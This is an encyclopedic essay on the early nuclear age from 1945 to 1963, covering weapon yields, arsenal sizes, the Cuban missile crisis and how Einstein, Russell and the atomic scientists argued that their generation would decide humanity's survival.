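# The early nuclear age as a claimed turning point for humanity

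## The bomb from 1945 to 1963: what happened and the terms needed

The early nuclear age began with the first atomic explosions in the summer of 1945 and lasted until the early 1960s. In that time the United States and the Soviet Union, wartime allies who became Cold War rivals, went from having no nuclear weapons to having nearly 29,000 between them. The largest bombs were more than a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The physicist Albert Einstein, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and many of the scientists who had worked on the first bombs publicly warned that the people then alive would decide whether humanity survived. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and scholars of the period still disagree about what to make of the warning.

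### Fission, fusion and yield

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump of metal, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain quantity, the critical mass, enough neutrons hit other nuclei for the number of fissions to grow at every step. If the number doubles each time, a kilogram of uranium can be split in about eighty steps, which take roughly a millionth of a second. The designer has to assemble a critical mass so fast that it does not blow itself apart before much of it has reacted. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel at another. The Nagasaki bomb used implosion, in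 which conventional explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium until it was dense enough to sustain the reaction.

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Its fuel is deuterium and tritium, heavy forms of hydrogen that combine into helium only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. A fission bomb supplies the heat and pressure. In the standard design, radiation from this first stage compresses and ignites a separate stage of fusion fuel. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so designers can add more without setting it off early, and the weapon's power has no natural limit.

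A nuclear weapon's yield is the energy it releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million tons. Fusion greatly increased yields. Wikipedia's *List of United States nuclear weapons tests* gives the yields of the two shots in Ivy, an American test series of 1952, as 500 kilotons for a very large fission bomb and 10,400 kilotons for the first big thermonuclear device. The largest nuclear explosion was a Soviet test in 1961, at 50 megatons.

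The usual comparison is between the Hiroshima bomb, which had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and the Bravo test, which the United States held at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Bravo's yield was 15 megatons, a thousand times as much and well over twice the 6 megatons its planners expected, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra tritium, which fused and added to the yield. Bravo dug a crater a mile wide and spread radioactive fallout far beyond the test site.

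A thousand times the yield does not mean a thousand times the destruction. The distance at which blast knocks down a given kind of building grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area inside that distance therefore grows with the yield to the power of two thirds:

radius ∝ Y^(1/3), area ∝ Y^(2/3)

The formula gives Bravo ten times the blast radius of the Hiroshima bomb and a hundred times the area. It also implies that ten 100-kiloton bombs, well spread out, would flatten about twice the area that a single one-megaton bomb would. Heat from large bombs carries further than blast in clear air, so the area at risk of fire grows more steeply with yield than the formula suggests. Neither total megatons nor the number of warheads alone is therefore a good guide to how much an arsenal could destroy.

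### From Hiroshima to the test ban

The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. According to *U.S. Nuclear Testing from Project Trinity to the Plowshare Program*, the Nagasaki bomb had the same design as the device American scientists had exploded in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert, three weeks before Hiroshima. Estimates of deaths in the two cities by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to more than 200,000. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

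For four years only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, and in January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb.

The hydrogen bomb was developed in stages, so accounts differ on its date. The Mike shot of November 1952, the larger of the two Ivy tests, proved the principle, but its liquid deuterium fuel needed refrigeration that made it far too bulky to use as a weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. Bravo used a dry solid fuel, which made it much smaller and lighter, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* describes it as the first deliverable thermonuclear device. Wikipedia's *Soviet Union and weapons of mass destruction* dates the first Soviet multi-stage test to 22 November 1955. Within about three years of Mike, the United States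 and the Soviet Union could both build weapons in the megaton range.

Until the late 1950s, only aircraft could deliver nuclear weapons over long distances, and the Soviet Union was weak in long-range bombers. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimate that it had about 40 bombers of intercontinental range at the end of 1956. In August 1957 a Soviet R-7 rocket made the first successful long flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October the same type of rocket put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. A missile could fly between the two countries in about half an hour, and neither side had a defence against it, whereas a bomber took many hours and fighters could shoot it down on the way. The 1957 flights were more a demonstration of the technology than evidence of a usable force. In Norris and Cochran's tables,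 American ICBM forces begin in 1959 and Soviet ones in 1960.

The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in western Cuba where Soviet crews were preparing medium-range ballistic missiles. President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later, and on 22 October he announced a naval "quarantine" of military shipments to the island. American commanders prepared an invasion. On 28 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to dismantle the missiles. In return the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Norris (2012), whose *The Cuban Missile Crisis* is the source for this chronology, adds that the crisis continued after 28 October. American bomber and missile forces stayed on heightened alert until late November while the two governments argued over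 which other weapons had to leave the island. Norris reports general agreement that the world came closer to nuclear war during the crisis than at any other time.

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the "Limited" Test Ban Treaty in many American documents. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and is still in force. Underground testing remained legal, and both sides continued it for decades.

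### The size of the arsenals

The American figures are unusually good for a military secret. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gave yearly warhead totals up to 1961 and the combined yield of the stockpile for every year. A later release by the department gave the warhead totals from 1962 on. The Soviet figures are estimates. Norris and Cochran explain that Moscow published virtually nothing about its forces and that American agencies often disagreed about them. The table's Soviet figure for 1955 comes from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, and the one for 1962 comes from Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*. The average yields are the combined yield divided by the number of warheads.

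| Year | US warheads | Combined US yield | Average per US warhead | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 megatons | 20 kilotons | 0 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 megatons | 1.2 megatons | about 200 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 12,825 megatons | 0.5 megatons | about 3,350 |

The official American count for 1962 is for 30 June, the end of the fiscal year. Norris estimates that the stockpile was about 26,400 during the Cuban crisis four months later, which is roughly consistent with the official count of 28,133 the following summer.

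Einstein and the first atomic scientists to speak out were therefore writing about a world with a handful of bombs. The numbers stayed small for a time even after the first Soviet test. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the site of the Indian disarmament campaign CNDP India, lists five Soviet warheads and 299 American ones in 1950. The great change in destructive power came with the hydrogen bomb. Between 1954 and 1955, the combined yield of the American stockpile rose more than eightfold, while the number of warheads rose by less than half.

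The total yield of the American nuclear arsenal peaked in 1960 at 20,491 megatons, about 1.4 million times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A year later it had fallen by nearly half, although the number of warheads had grown by a fifth. The military was retiring very large bombs and adding small ones. Kristensen and Norris note that by 1962 most American warheads were for battlefield weapons.

Each side could have used only part of its stockpile at short notice. Kristensen and Norris estimate that at the height of the Cuban crisis the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use on command and the Soviet Union perhaps 300 to 500. Norris gives the American force a combined yield of about 6,300 megatons. The Soviet Union could send about 42 ICBMs and 160 bombers against the United States itself, and the bombers would have had to get through a large air-defence system. The two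 sides were much closer to equal in Europe. Norris counts about 500 American weapons in and around Europe that could reach the western Soviet Union, and slightly more Soviet weapons that could hit European targets.

The arsenals kept growing after the test ban. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the world total kept rising, to more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. So the date when the danger looks greatest depends partly on the measure. American megatonnage peaked in 1960, the number of warheads in the world peaked in the 1980s, and the sharpest confrontation came in 1962.

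### Three outcomes, and the terms for them

The ruin of cities, the end of civilisation and the end of mankind are three different events, but writers of the period often moved from one to the next within a page as if they were the same.

A very destructive war kills many people and wrecks the countries that fight it, but leaves working states, farms, industry and knowledge elsewhere. A war can fit this definition even if its death toll is enormous. The world had about 3.1 billion people in 1962, and a war that killed 500 million of them would have been the worst disaster in recorded history but would still have left more than four fifths of humanity alive.

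The collapse of civilisation goes further. Trade, government and large-scale food production break down across most or all of the world, and many people who survived the explosions die of hunger and disease. Some people live through it, and their descendants might rebuild within a few centuries, much later, or never.

Extinction means that nobody is left. It requires some mechanism that reaches every inhabited place, including countries that no one has a reason to bomb, so predicting it takes evidence beyond what is needed to predict ruined cities.

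An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, long after this period. A collapse of civilization meets the definition only if humanity never recovers. A war that kills a very large number of people does not meet it by itself, but could lead to something that does, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

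Both governments came to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Deterrence requires weapons that would survive a first strike and an opponent who believes their owner would use them. Kennedy made an explicit deterrent threat in his address of 22 October 1962. He said the United States would regard any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union.

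### The claim and three readings of it

The decisive-generation claim is that the actions of people alive at a given time will determine whether humanity survives or what its long future is like. Einstein, Russell and their allies made a claim of this kind about themselves and their contemporaries. They went further than saying that nuclear war was possible or would be terrible, because their claim meant that the outcome was still open, depended on the people of those years, and would have lasting consequences.

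According to the false-alarm reading, nuclear war was never likely enough, or never destructive enough, to justify the claim. Either reason is sufficient. Someone who believes that a full-scale war would have killed everyone can still call the alarm false by arguing that neither government was ever going to start one. Others may think that war came very close but argue that most of humanity would have survived and recovered.

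According to the survived-turning-point reading, the original claim is largely right, in that the danger was real and peaked in this period, and humanity survived by choice, luck or both. The balance between choice and luck matters because a generation that escaped by luck did little to determine the outcome of a decisive moment.

According to the continuing-risk reading, the danger began in 1945 and persists, so no single generation settles it. People who hold this view can agree with Einstein and Russell about the weapons but not about the date. The people of 1950 could have destroyed humanity but could not make it permanently safe, and the same has been true of every generation since.

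A person can consistently read the three outcomes differently. For example, they could think that talk of extinction was a false alarm in 1962, when the arsenals were smaller than they later became, but that the collapse of civilisation was a real danger then and still is.

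## What Einstein, Russell and the atomic scientists claimed

The decisive-generation claim has four parts, and each can be true without the others. The stakes claim is that a nuclear war could end civilisation or the human race. The timing claim is that the outcome will become clear within years or decades. The influence claim is that people now alive can change that outcome. The uniqueness claim is that nobody else can, because earlier generations lacked the power and later ones will inherit a result they cannot alter. Einstein, Russell and their allies almost always made the stakes and influence claims. They were much less definite about timing, and several of them wrote things that contradict uniqueness.

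### From ruined cities to "universal death"

Russell was writing his first article on the bomb when he learned of the attack on Nagasaki, three days after Hiroshima. In the article, *The Atomic Bomb*, which the Glasgow paper *Forward* printed as "The Bomb and Civilization", Russell (1945) wrote that either "we shall all perish" or people would have to acquire a little common sense. Yet the war he described would leave survivors. Large cities, laboratories and centres of government on both sides would disappear, and people would live in small farming communities on local produce, as in the Dark Ages, without the skill or resources to make more bombs.

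Russell was just as imprecise about human extinction in his House of Lords speech of 28 November 1945. He said that unless people abolished war, "man will drop out" and the planet might be happier. Later in the speech he predicted "mere remnants, a few people in outlying districts", who would have lost the traditions of civilisation. Russell (1961) reprinted the speech in full in *Has Man a Future?* and withdrew nothing. The speech also explained that an atomic bomb might be able to set off the fusion of hydrogen, which the Mike test confirmed seven years later.

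Einstein expected civilisation to survive an atomic war. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper reprint of his interview in the November 1945 *Atlantic Monthly*, he guessed that such a war might kill two-thirds of the world's people but would leave enough books and enough thinking men to start again. The radio commentator Raymond Swing wrote the piece up, and Time's *Einstein on Politics* called it ghost-written, so the exact words may be Swing's. Einstein also described the bomb's effect as quantitative rather than qualitative. He thought that war between sovereign powers had been certain before 1945 and that the bomb only made it more destructive.

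Einstein's estimates then grew darker. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), as reprinted by Reader Supported News, he expected little civilisation to survive another war. According to Bush's *Einstein Opposes the H-Bomb* (2013), he appeared on Eleanor Roosevelt's new television programme on 12 February 1950, two weeks after Truman's announcement about the hydrogen bomb. He warned that if the project succeeded, it would be technically possible to poison the atmosphere with radioactivity and so end all life on earth. That same week, the Trotskyist journalist Bell (1950) compared this warning with Einstein's 1945 estimate to show how much the new bomb differed from the old one.

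Russell's own estimate changed after the Bravo test. His BBC radio talk *Man's Peril* (Russell, 1954) reached six or seven million people on 23 December. In it he treated the loss of London, New York and Moscow as a minor disaster from which the world might recover in a few centuries, and he feared fallout more. A hydrogen bomb that explodes near the ground or under water throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and they sink slowly over a wide area as dust or rain. Dust from Bravo had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the zone American experts thought dangerous. Nobody knew how far such particles could spread, but Russell told his listeners that the best authorities unanimously thought a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race.

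The authorities Russell quoted had not gone so far. Lord Adrian, a physiologist and president of the British Association, spoke of "the possibility" of a level of radioactivity that no one could tolerate or escape. Air Chief Marshal Sir Philip Joubert also wrote of a possibility of total destruction. Sir John Slessor, a former head of the Royal Air Force, called a world war "general suicide", a stronger phrase that does not explain how everyone would die. Russell conceded later in the talk that no expert called the worst results certain, only possible. Listeners may have missed this, as *Television and Radio* (The Spectator, 1954) took him to mean that fallout would probably extinguish all human, animal and vegetable life.

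Seven months later Russell used weaker words in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), which repeated most of the broadcast. It said that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race. Russell had closed the broadcast by telling people who could not forget their quarrels that "nothing lies before you but universal death" (McMaster University, *Man's Peril*). In the Manifesto he changed this to "the risk of universal death". The Manifesto also lowered the power of the largest feasible bomb from 25,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb to 2,500 times. If the Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons, the broadcast's figure is 375 megatons, more than seven times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, and the Manifesto's is 37.5 megatons, which the Soviet Union exceeded in 1961.

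The Manifesto's warning was also conditional on a war. Its logic is a product of three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(world war) × P(nuclear use, given a world war) × P(extinction, given nuclear use)

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto called nuclear use in a future world war certain and extinction in a nuclear war possible. It gave no probability that a world war would start, so readers cannot work out from it how likely the signatories thought human extinction was.

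Diplomacy also shaped the wording. In August 1955 Russell asked a London conference of parliamentarians and scientists to declare that nuclear weapons threatened civilised life "and possibly even" mankind. After discussions with the Soviet delegates, the conference unanimously passed a text about "immeasurable suffering and destruction" instead. The delegates also agreed only that states might use such weapons in a world war, where Russell had written that they certainly would. Joint statements like this show what people with different loyalties would sign, and an individual signatory may have believed something stronger.

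In 1961, writing alone, Russell listed extinction as one of several possible outcomes of nuclear war. The war might instead leave scattered bands of plunderers or, at best, harsh governments that rationed every necessity. He also noted that fallout tends not to cross the Equator. The only prediction he called "practically certain" was that "scientific man", meaning people capable of modern technology, would not survive long while separate states kept their own armed forces. To argue that extinction was plausible, he turned to the cobalt bomb, a hydrogen bomb with a cobalt casing that the explosion would turn into a slowly decaying radioactive form. He quoted the chemist Linus Pauling's estimate that enough cobalt bombs to kill everyone would cost six billion dollars, a twentieth of the world's annual arms spending.

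### Whether talk of extinction began in 1954

The philosopher and historian Émile Torres dates the change to the Bravo test of 1954. In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, Torres (2023) argues that almost nobody connected nuclear weapons with human extinction before Bravo, and that such talk was "pretty much everywhere" immediately afterwards. Instruments detected traces of Bravo's fallout in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and parts of Europe, which showed people how a war might reach countries that no one had bombed. Russell's writings fit this account closely. In 1945 he followed his apocalyptic phrases with a description of a ruined countryside where people still lived, but he included no such description in 1954.

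Einstein gave his television warning four years before the Bravo test, so the test cannot have prompted it. Two weeks after his warning, the physicist Leo Szilard described how a bomb designed to spread radioactivity could kill everyone on earth, in a national radio discussion, *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). The idea was well enough known that a news magazine attacked it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, also hinted at human extinction before Bravo. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) wrote of the light of history, "if indeed there is to be history".

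Hints that the bomb might end humanity already appear in 1945. Russell mentioned a fear among the bomb's designers that it might destroy the whole planet, though he added that they had overcome the difficulty. In September, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, Einstein called world government the only salvation for "civilization and the human race". He told Swing soon afterwards that civilisation would recover, so the September remark looks more like emphasis than a forecast.

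A weaker form of Torres's thesis is therefore still defensible. Before the Bravo test, a few prominent scientists warned of extinction, mostly from a weapon that nobody had built yet. Far more people repeated the warning after the test, when it concerned a weapon that both sides had or would soon have. It is hard to judge from famous texts how many more, and Torres gives no count in the essay.

### How much time there was

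These writers set one deadline for acting and another for the war itself. In August 1945 Russell thought people had "the few years" of the American monopoly in which to put the bomb under an international authority, because the United States would have little to bargain with once other countries had bombs. Einstein agreed that the secret would not last and rejected a gradual approach, because each further year of secrecy would make the Soviet Union more suspicious. Pauling made a similar argument with a new deadline after the American monopoly ended in 1949. In his petition of January 1958, which 9,235 scientists signed, he argued that states could still agree on control while only three of them had nuclear weapons.

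The warnings were vaguer about when war would come. Russell told the Lords that he did not expect a great war within ten years. The Manifesto said that readers and those they loved were in "imminent danger" but gave no date. The novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow was unusual in giving a time limit, which he put at ten years in 1960.

Russell supplied an argument in 1961 for why the danger could not wait. American radar operators, he wrote, had mistaken flights of birds and once the moon for Soviet missiles, and bombers had taken off before anyone found the error. An accidental war was not very probable in any given month, but over the years of a long cold war it became "almost a certainty". If the monthly chance is p and never changes, the chance of war within n months is

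1 − (1 − p)^n

Russell gave no value for p, the monthly chance of nuclear war. If it were one in a hundred, war would be about 70 per cent likely within ten years. The conclusion depends on p not falling, but better warning systems or calmer relations would lower it. The conclusion also covers any nuclear war, including one that humanity would survive.

### What people could do about it

Most of these writers assumed that people could still prevent the catastrophe if they changed how they thought. Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, published "Modern Man Is Obsolete" in August 1945, arguing that the bomb had made national sovereignty out of date. In May 1946 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a fundraising and educational body chaired by Einstein, asked Americans for money to explain the new weapons to the public. Einstein wrote in the appeal that the atom had changed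 everything "save our modes of thinking", and that people were drifting towards an unparalleled catastrophe. The committee later reprinted his *Atomic War or Peace* to promote discussion of international control. These appeals claim influence very confidently and describe the stakes in very general terms. Most of these writers wanted a world government, or at least an international authority with a monopoly of nuclear weapons.

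Some who believed that people could act still doubted that they would. In August 1945 Russell called his own plan for an international authority "Utopian", because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept it. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the bomb from the 1950s, thought the obstacle was limited imagination, since people could now make things whose effects they could not picture or properly fear.

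In *Man's Peril* Russell explained the deadlock by comparing the two sides to duellists. Each may dread the fight and want a settlement but would look like a coward for saying so, so friends of both have to propose terms that the two can accept at the same time. Russell suggested that neutral countries could act as these friends, and asked them to appoint experts to report on what a hydrogen-bomb war would do to neutrals as well as to the countries fighting it.

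Neutral India published a scientific report on the effects of nuclear explosions in 1956. Russell later praised it but noted that few people in either bloc knew of it. Before it appeared, he had turned to scientists directly, seeking a statement from a few very eminent ones, including both Communists and anti-Communists. Einstein agreed to sign days before his death in April 1955, and Russell released the text in London on 9 July. Eleven people signed it, and all but two, Leopold Infeld and Joseph Rotblat, were Nobel laureates, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*.

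The Manifesto called for an international conference of scientists, which took two years to arrange. Few scientists could pay their own fares, and Russell wanted no money from established organisations. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid much of the cost and lent his estate at Pugwash, Nova Scotia. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, 22 scientists came in 1957: seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese, two Britons, two Canadians and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. They divided into groups on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibilities of scientists, and set up a continuing committee under Russell. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have met ever since. Russell valued the committee work at the 1957 meeting less than the fact that people from both blocs had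 talked without bargaining.

### Whether only that generation could settle it

These texts give the least support to the claim that the generation was unique, which is what would make it decisive. Russell hoped in August 1945 that if mankind failed to create an authority by agreement, the winner of the next world war might be strong enough to impose peace, and that "ordered progress" could then resume. Einstein went further in a 1947 article, extracted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), calling world government certain to come in time, even after another world war, and leaving open only how much harm would come first. On this view his contemporaries could spare the world a terrible war, but the long-run outcome would be much the same whether or not they did.

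Other writers denied that any generation could end the nuclear threat permanently. The third Pugwash conference, meeting in Austria in September 1958, declared that knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons "can never be destroyed", so the weapons would always remain a potential threat. The conference thought a major industrial power at war could start making them again in less than a year. Anders agreed that the threat was permanent. In his *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962), he called the period after Hiroshima the last age of humanity, however long it lasted, because humanity would be able to destroy itself for as long as it existed.

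The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, argued in "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955) that technologies had grown too powerful for a planet of fixed size divided into small states. He treated nuclear weapons as one example of this problem, which he expected to worsen until at least 1980. He thought that banning particular inventions would not resolve it and that people would have to rely on patience, flexibility and intelligence from day to day.

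A generation that avoided war would still pass the danger on to its children unless it left something that kept preventing war after its death. Russell came closest to saying how this could be done in his 1945 speech to the Lords. He predicted that a strong international body with sole control of atomic energy would be "a self-perpetuating system" and that habits of peace would grow up around it. If he was right, and if the chance to create such a body would soon vanish, his generation was in a special position. But he never argued that a later generation could not create one.

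| Text | Stakes | How soon | Could people then alive change the outcome? | Could only they? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, August 1945 | End of civilisation if both sides use atomic bombs | A few years to act | Yes, though he doubted that they would | No |
| Einstein, November 1945 | Perhaps two-thirds of people dead, civilisation restored | Before the American monopoly ends | Yes, by quick agreement | No |
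| Emergency Committee, May 1946 | "Unparalleled catastrophe", undefined | Already drifting towards it | Yes, by thinking differently | No clear claim |
| Russell, December 1954 | Extinction "quite likely" in a hydrogen-bomb war | No date | Yes, with help from neutrals | No clear claim |
| Russell and Einstein, July 1955 | Extinction possible in such a war | "Imminent danger", no date | Yes, by renouncing war | No clear claim |
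| Von Neumann, 1955 | Survival in doubt, from technology in general | Crisis growing until at least 1980 | Yes, case by case | No |
| Russell, 1961 | Extinction possible; "scientific man" almost certainly doomed if states keep their arms | Not long, though luck could delay it | Yes, through a single world authority | No clear claim |

The philosopher Karl Jaspers put the choice more starkly than anyone in the table. Torres quotes him as writing in 1958 that either all mankind would perish or "the moral-political condition of man" would change. Jaspers claimed, without hedging, that humanity's survival was at stake and that people could influence the outcome.

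### Contemporaries who disagreed

In a recollection quoted by Humanists UK, Russell wrote that the peers who heard him speak in 1945 all applauded and none called his fears excessive, but that they all thought the danger was "a question for their grandchildren". Nine years later he gave a broadcast about a bomb a thousand times as powerful as those of 1945.

Critics of the 1950 warnings attacked both the physics and the motives behind them. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that some critics thought Szilard and the chemist Harrison Brown had confused the worst possibilities of the future with the present, while harsher ones accused them of helping to frighten Americans into concessions to Russia. The magazine pointed out that nobody yet knew how hydrogen bombs would work, and that there was "an enormous difference" between destroying a city and ending all life. Robert Bacher, a physicist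 who had worked on the wartime bomb, made a similar case in a Caltech magazine. He accepted that the weapon had terrifying possibilities, but he thought some of the events under discussion were too improbable to consider seriously at the time, and he objected to the idea that enough fear would end war. The argument that the bomb was hypothetical held only until 1952. The distinction between destroying a city and ending all life was sound, and Russell's loose language in 1945 shows why it was needed.

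Opposition to the Manifesto was more political and did not address what a nuclear war would do. Some of the scientists Russell invited to sign refused, and some of them criticised it in public. The United States Senate's internal security subcommittee later investigated Pugwash. By Russell's hostile account, the subcommittee assumed in its report that any Westerner who wanted to reduce tension must lean towards Communism and that Soviet scientists would outwit the rest. It also pointed out that his views had changed between 1948 and 1959, and mentioned his age. Russell replied that only the United States had had atomic bombs in 1948, and that both sides had hydrogen bombs by 1959.

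Some anti-Communists accepted that extinction was possible but preferred that risk to a Communist victory. Jaspers took a version of this position seriously because he feared that totalitarian rule would destroy whatever made life worth living. Russell replied that past tyrannies had reformed or fallen in time, and that improvement remains possible for as long as people exist. He assumed that a tyranny with modern technology would be no harder to remove than the old ones.

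Herman Kahn, an American strategist, challenged the claimed stakes of nuclear war in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His table of outcomes for wars of different sizes ran from 2 million American dead and one year of recovery to 160 million dead and 100 years of recovery. He wanted to spend 30 billion dollars on shelters and other civil defence, which he argued could move the country towards the better end of that range. Russell responded that survivors would face poisoned food and water, few hospitals or doctors and no transport, and that many, if not most, would probably go insane. He cited no evidence for the prediction about insanity. Kahn had to assume that people who emerged from the shelters would be able and willing to rebuild.

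## The argument that only world government could prevent destruction

Einstein, Russell and many of the atomic scientists doubted that ordinary treaties between independent states could keep the peace for long. Their argument for a higher authority has six premises:

1. No country can keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years.
2. There is no adequate defence against it.
3. Sovereign states go to war sooner or later.
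4. The next great war will be nuclear and will ruin both sides.
5. Only an authority above the states, with a monopoly of the main weapons, can stop them from fighting.
6. The authority has to come soon, because every year of rival arms-building makes agreement harder.

The slogan for the conclusion, "one world or none", appeared in the headline of The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) on 18 August, nine days after Nagasaki. The argument depends most on its third premise, that war is certain as long as states are sovereign. If that is true, even a very risky way of ending their sovereignty can look reasonable. Einstein's plan for a world government without Russia and Russell's idea of an ultimatum to Moscow both relied on this reasoning.

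### Secrecy and defence

Physicists had reached the first two premises before the public knew the bomb existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill during the war and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill suggested locking him up, or at least making him see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, *Once More Into the Breach*, 2021).

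On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory told the government in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. The report said that British scientists knew almost as much as the Americans, and that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Cornering the world's uranium would not work either, because Russia had a fifth of the earth's land and was bound to have some. The scientists expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

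General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, told a Senate committee that the Russians would need 20 to 60 years to build a bomb. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought they might do it in three, according to Time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Spies inside the American project had sped up the work, probably by a year or two, but Groves's estimate would have been far too long even without their help.

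The scientists were also largely right about defence. The radar expert Louis Ridenour argued in 1946 that even elaborate precautions would let a good proportion of bombs through, and that a few would be enough. The physicist Edward Condon worried more about saboteurs. Time's *World War III Preview* quotes him as saying that someone could keep twenty thousand tons of TNT "under the counter of a candy store", and that guarding against this would take a police state tighter than any in history. Nobody has attacked a city with a smuggled bomb. Ridenour's pessimism about interception has held up better, because no country has built a defence that could stop a large missile attack.

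Franck and his colleagues saw one alternative to an agreement, which was to scatter American factories and city populations. They calculated that an enemy could cripple the country by destroying a hundred blocks of five square miles each. Dispersal would deter a surprise attack if it left no 500 square miles worth attacking. The scheme would work only while bombs were scarce, and they admitted the "staggering difficulties" of rebuilding a nation in this way. Einstein was glad that nobody had tried it, because he thought it would convince other countries that the United States had resigned itself to atomic war and was preparing for one.

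### From control of the bomb to world government

These two premises show that states needed some kind of agreement, but not that they needed a world government. Franck and his colleagues thought the best protection would be an authority that made all resort to force impossible, but that without one, a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race could still prevent destruction. They proposed rationing uranium ore or accounting exactly for every pound mined. They also advised against a surprise attack on Japan, because it would be hard to persuade the world to trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. They wanted the bomb demonstrated first in a desert or on a barren island. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Secretary of War Henry Stimson ever saw their report, and his advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without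 warning.

After Hiroshima, the scientists could speak in public. Manhattan Project veterans formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon admitted all scientists and became the Federation of American Scientists. Some in the movement immediately advocated world government. Four scientists at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, wrote to 154 prominent people, mostly American and British, to ask how to create one. They wrote that no confederation could give lasting peace and that nations must surrender the power to declare war and keep armies. More than a hundred people replied, according to Inkstick, a magazine on security policy.

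In 1946 the federation published *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Compton, Bohr and others. Its seventeen contributors included five Nobel laureates, the commander of the US Army Air Forces and the columnist Walter Lippmann. The paperback cost a dollar and sold a hundred thousand copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*. A short animated film of the same title presented the case to audiences that year.

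The contributors agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Leo Szilard thought inspection could prevent an arms race if an international body of scientists did the monitoring. He also wanted governments to guarantee immunity to any scientist or engineer who reported a violation in their own country. Einstein proposed a supranational army. In a private letter written in the first years after the war, he complained that physicists opposed secret armament but shied away from world government, and he called those who hoped for some clever compromise "sloppy intellects".

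Einstein's 1945 plan gave few details of how a world government would work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would commit all their military strength to it, and the Russians would write the first draft of its constitution, to calm their suspicions. One negotiator from each country would settle the text. Einstein wanted the new government to intervene wherever a minority oppressed a majority, but he exempted the Soviet Union, whose internal conditions he did not consider a threat to peace. He said he feared a world tyranny but feared another war more. Time reported that "practical internationalists maintained a polite silence" about the three-man committee, and that other scientists disliked his talk of "the secret" of the bomb after they had tried to show that there was no real secret.

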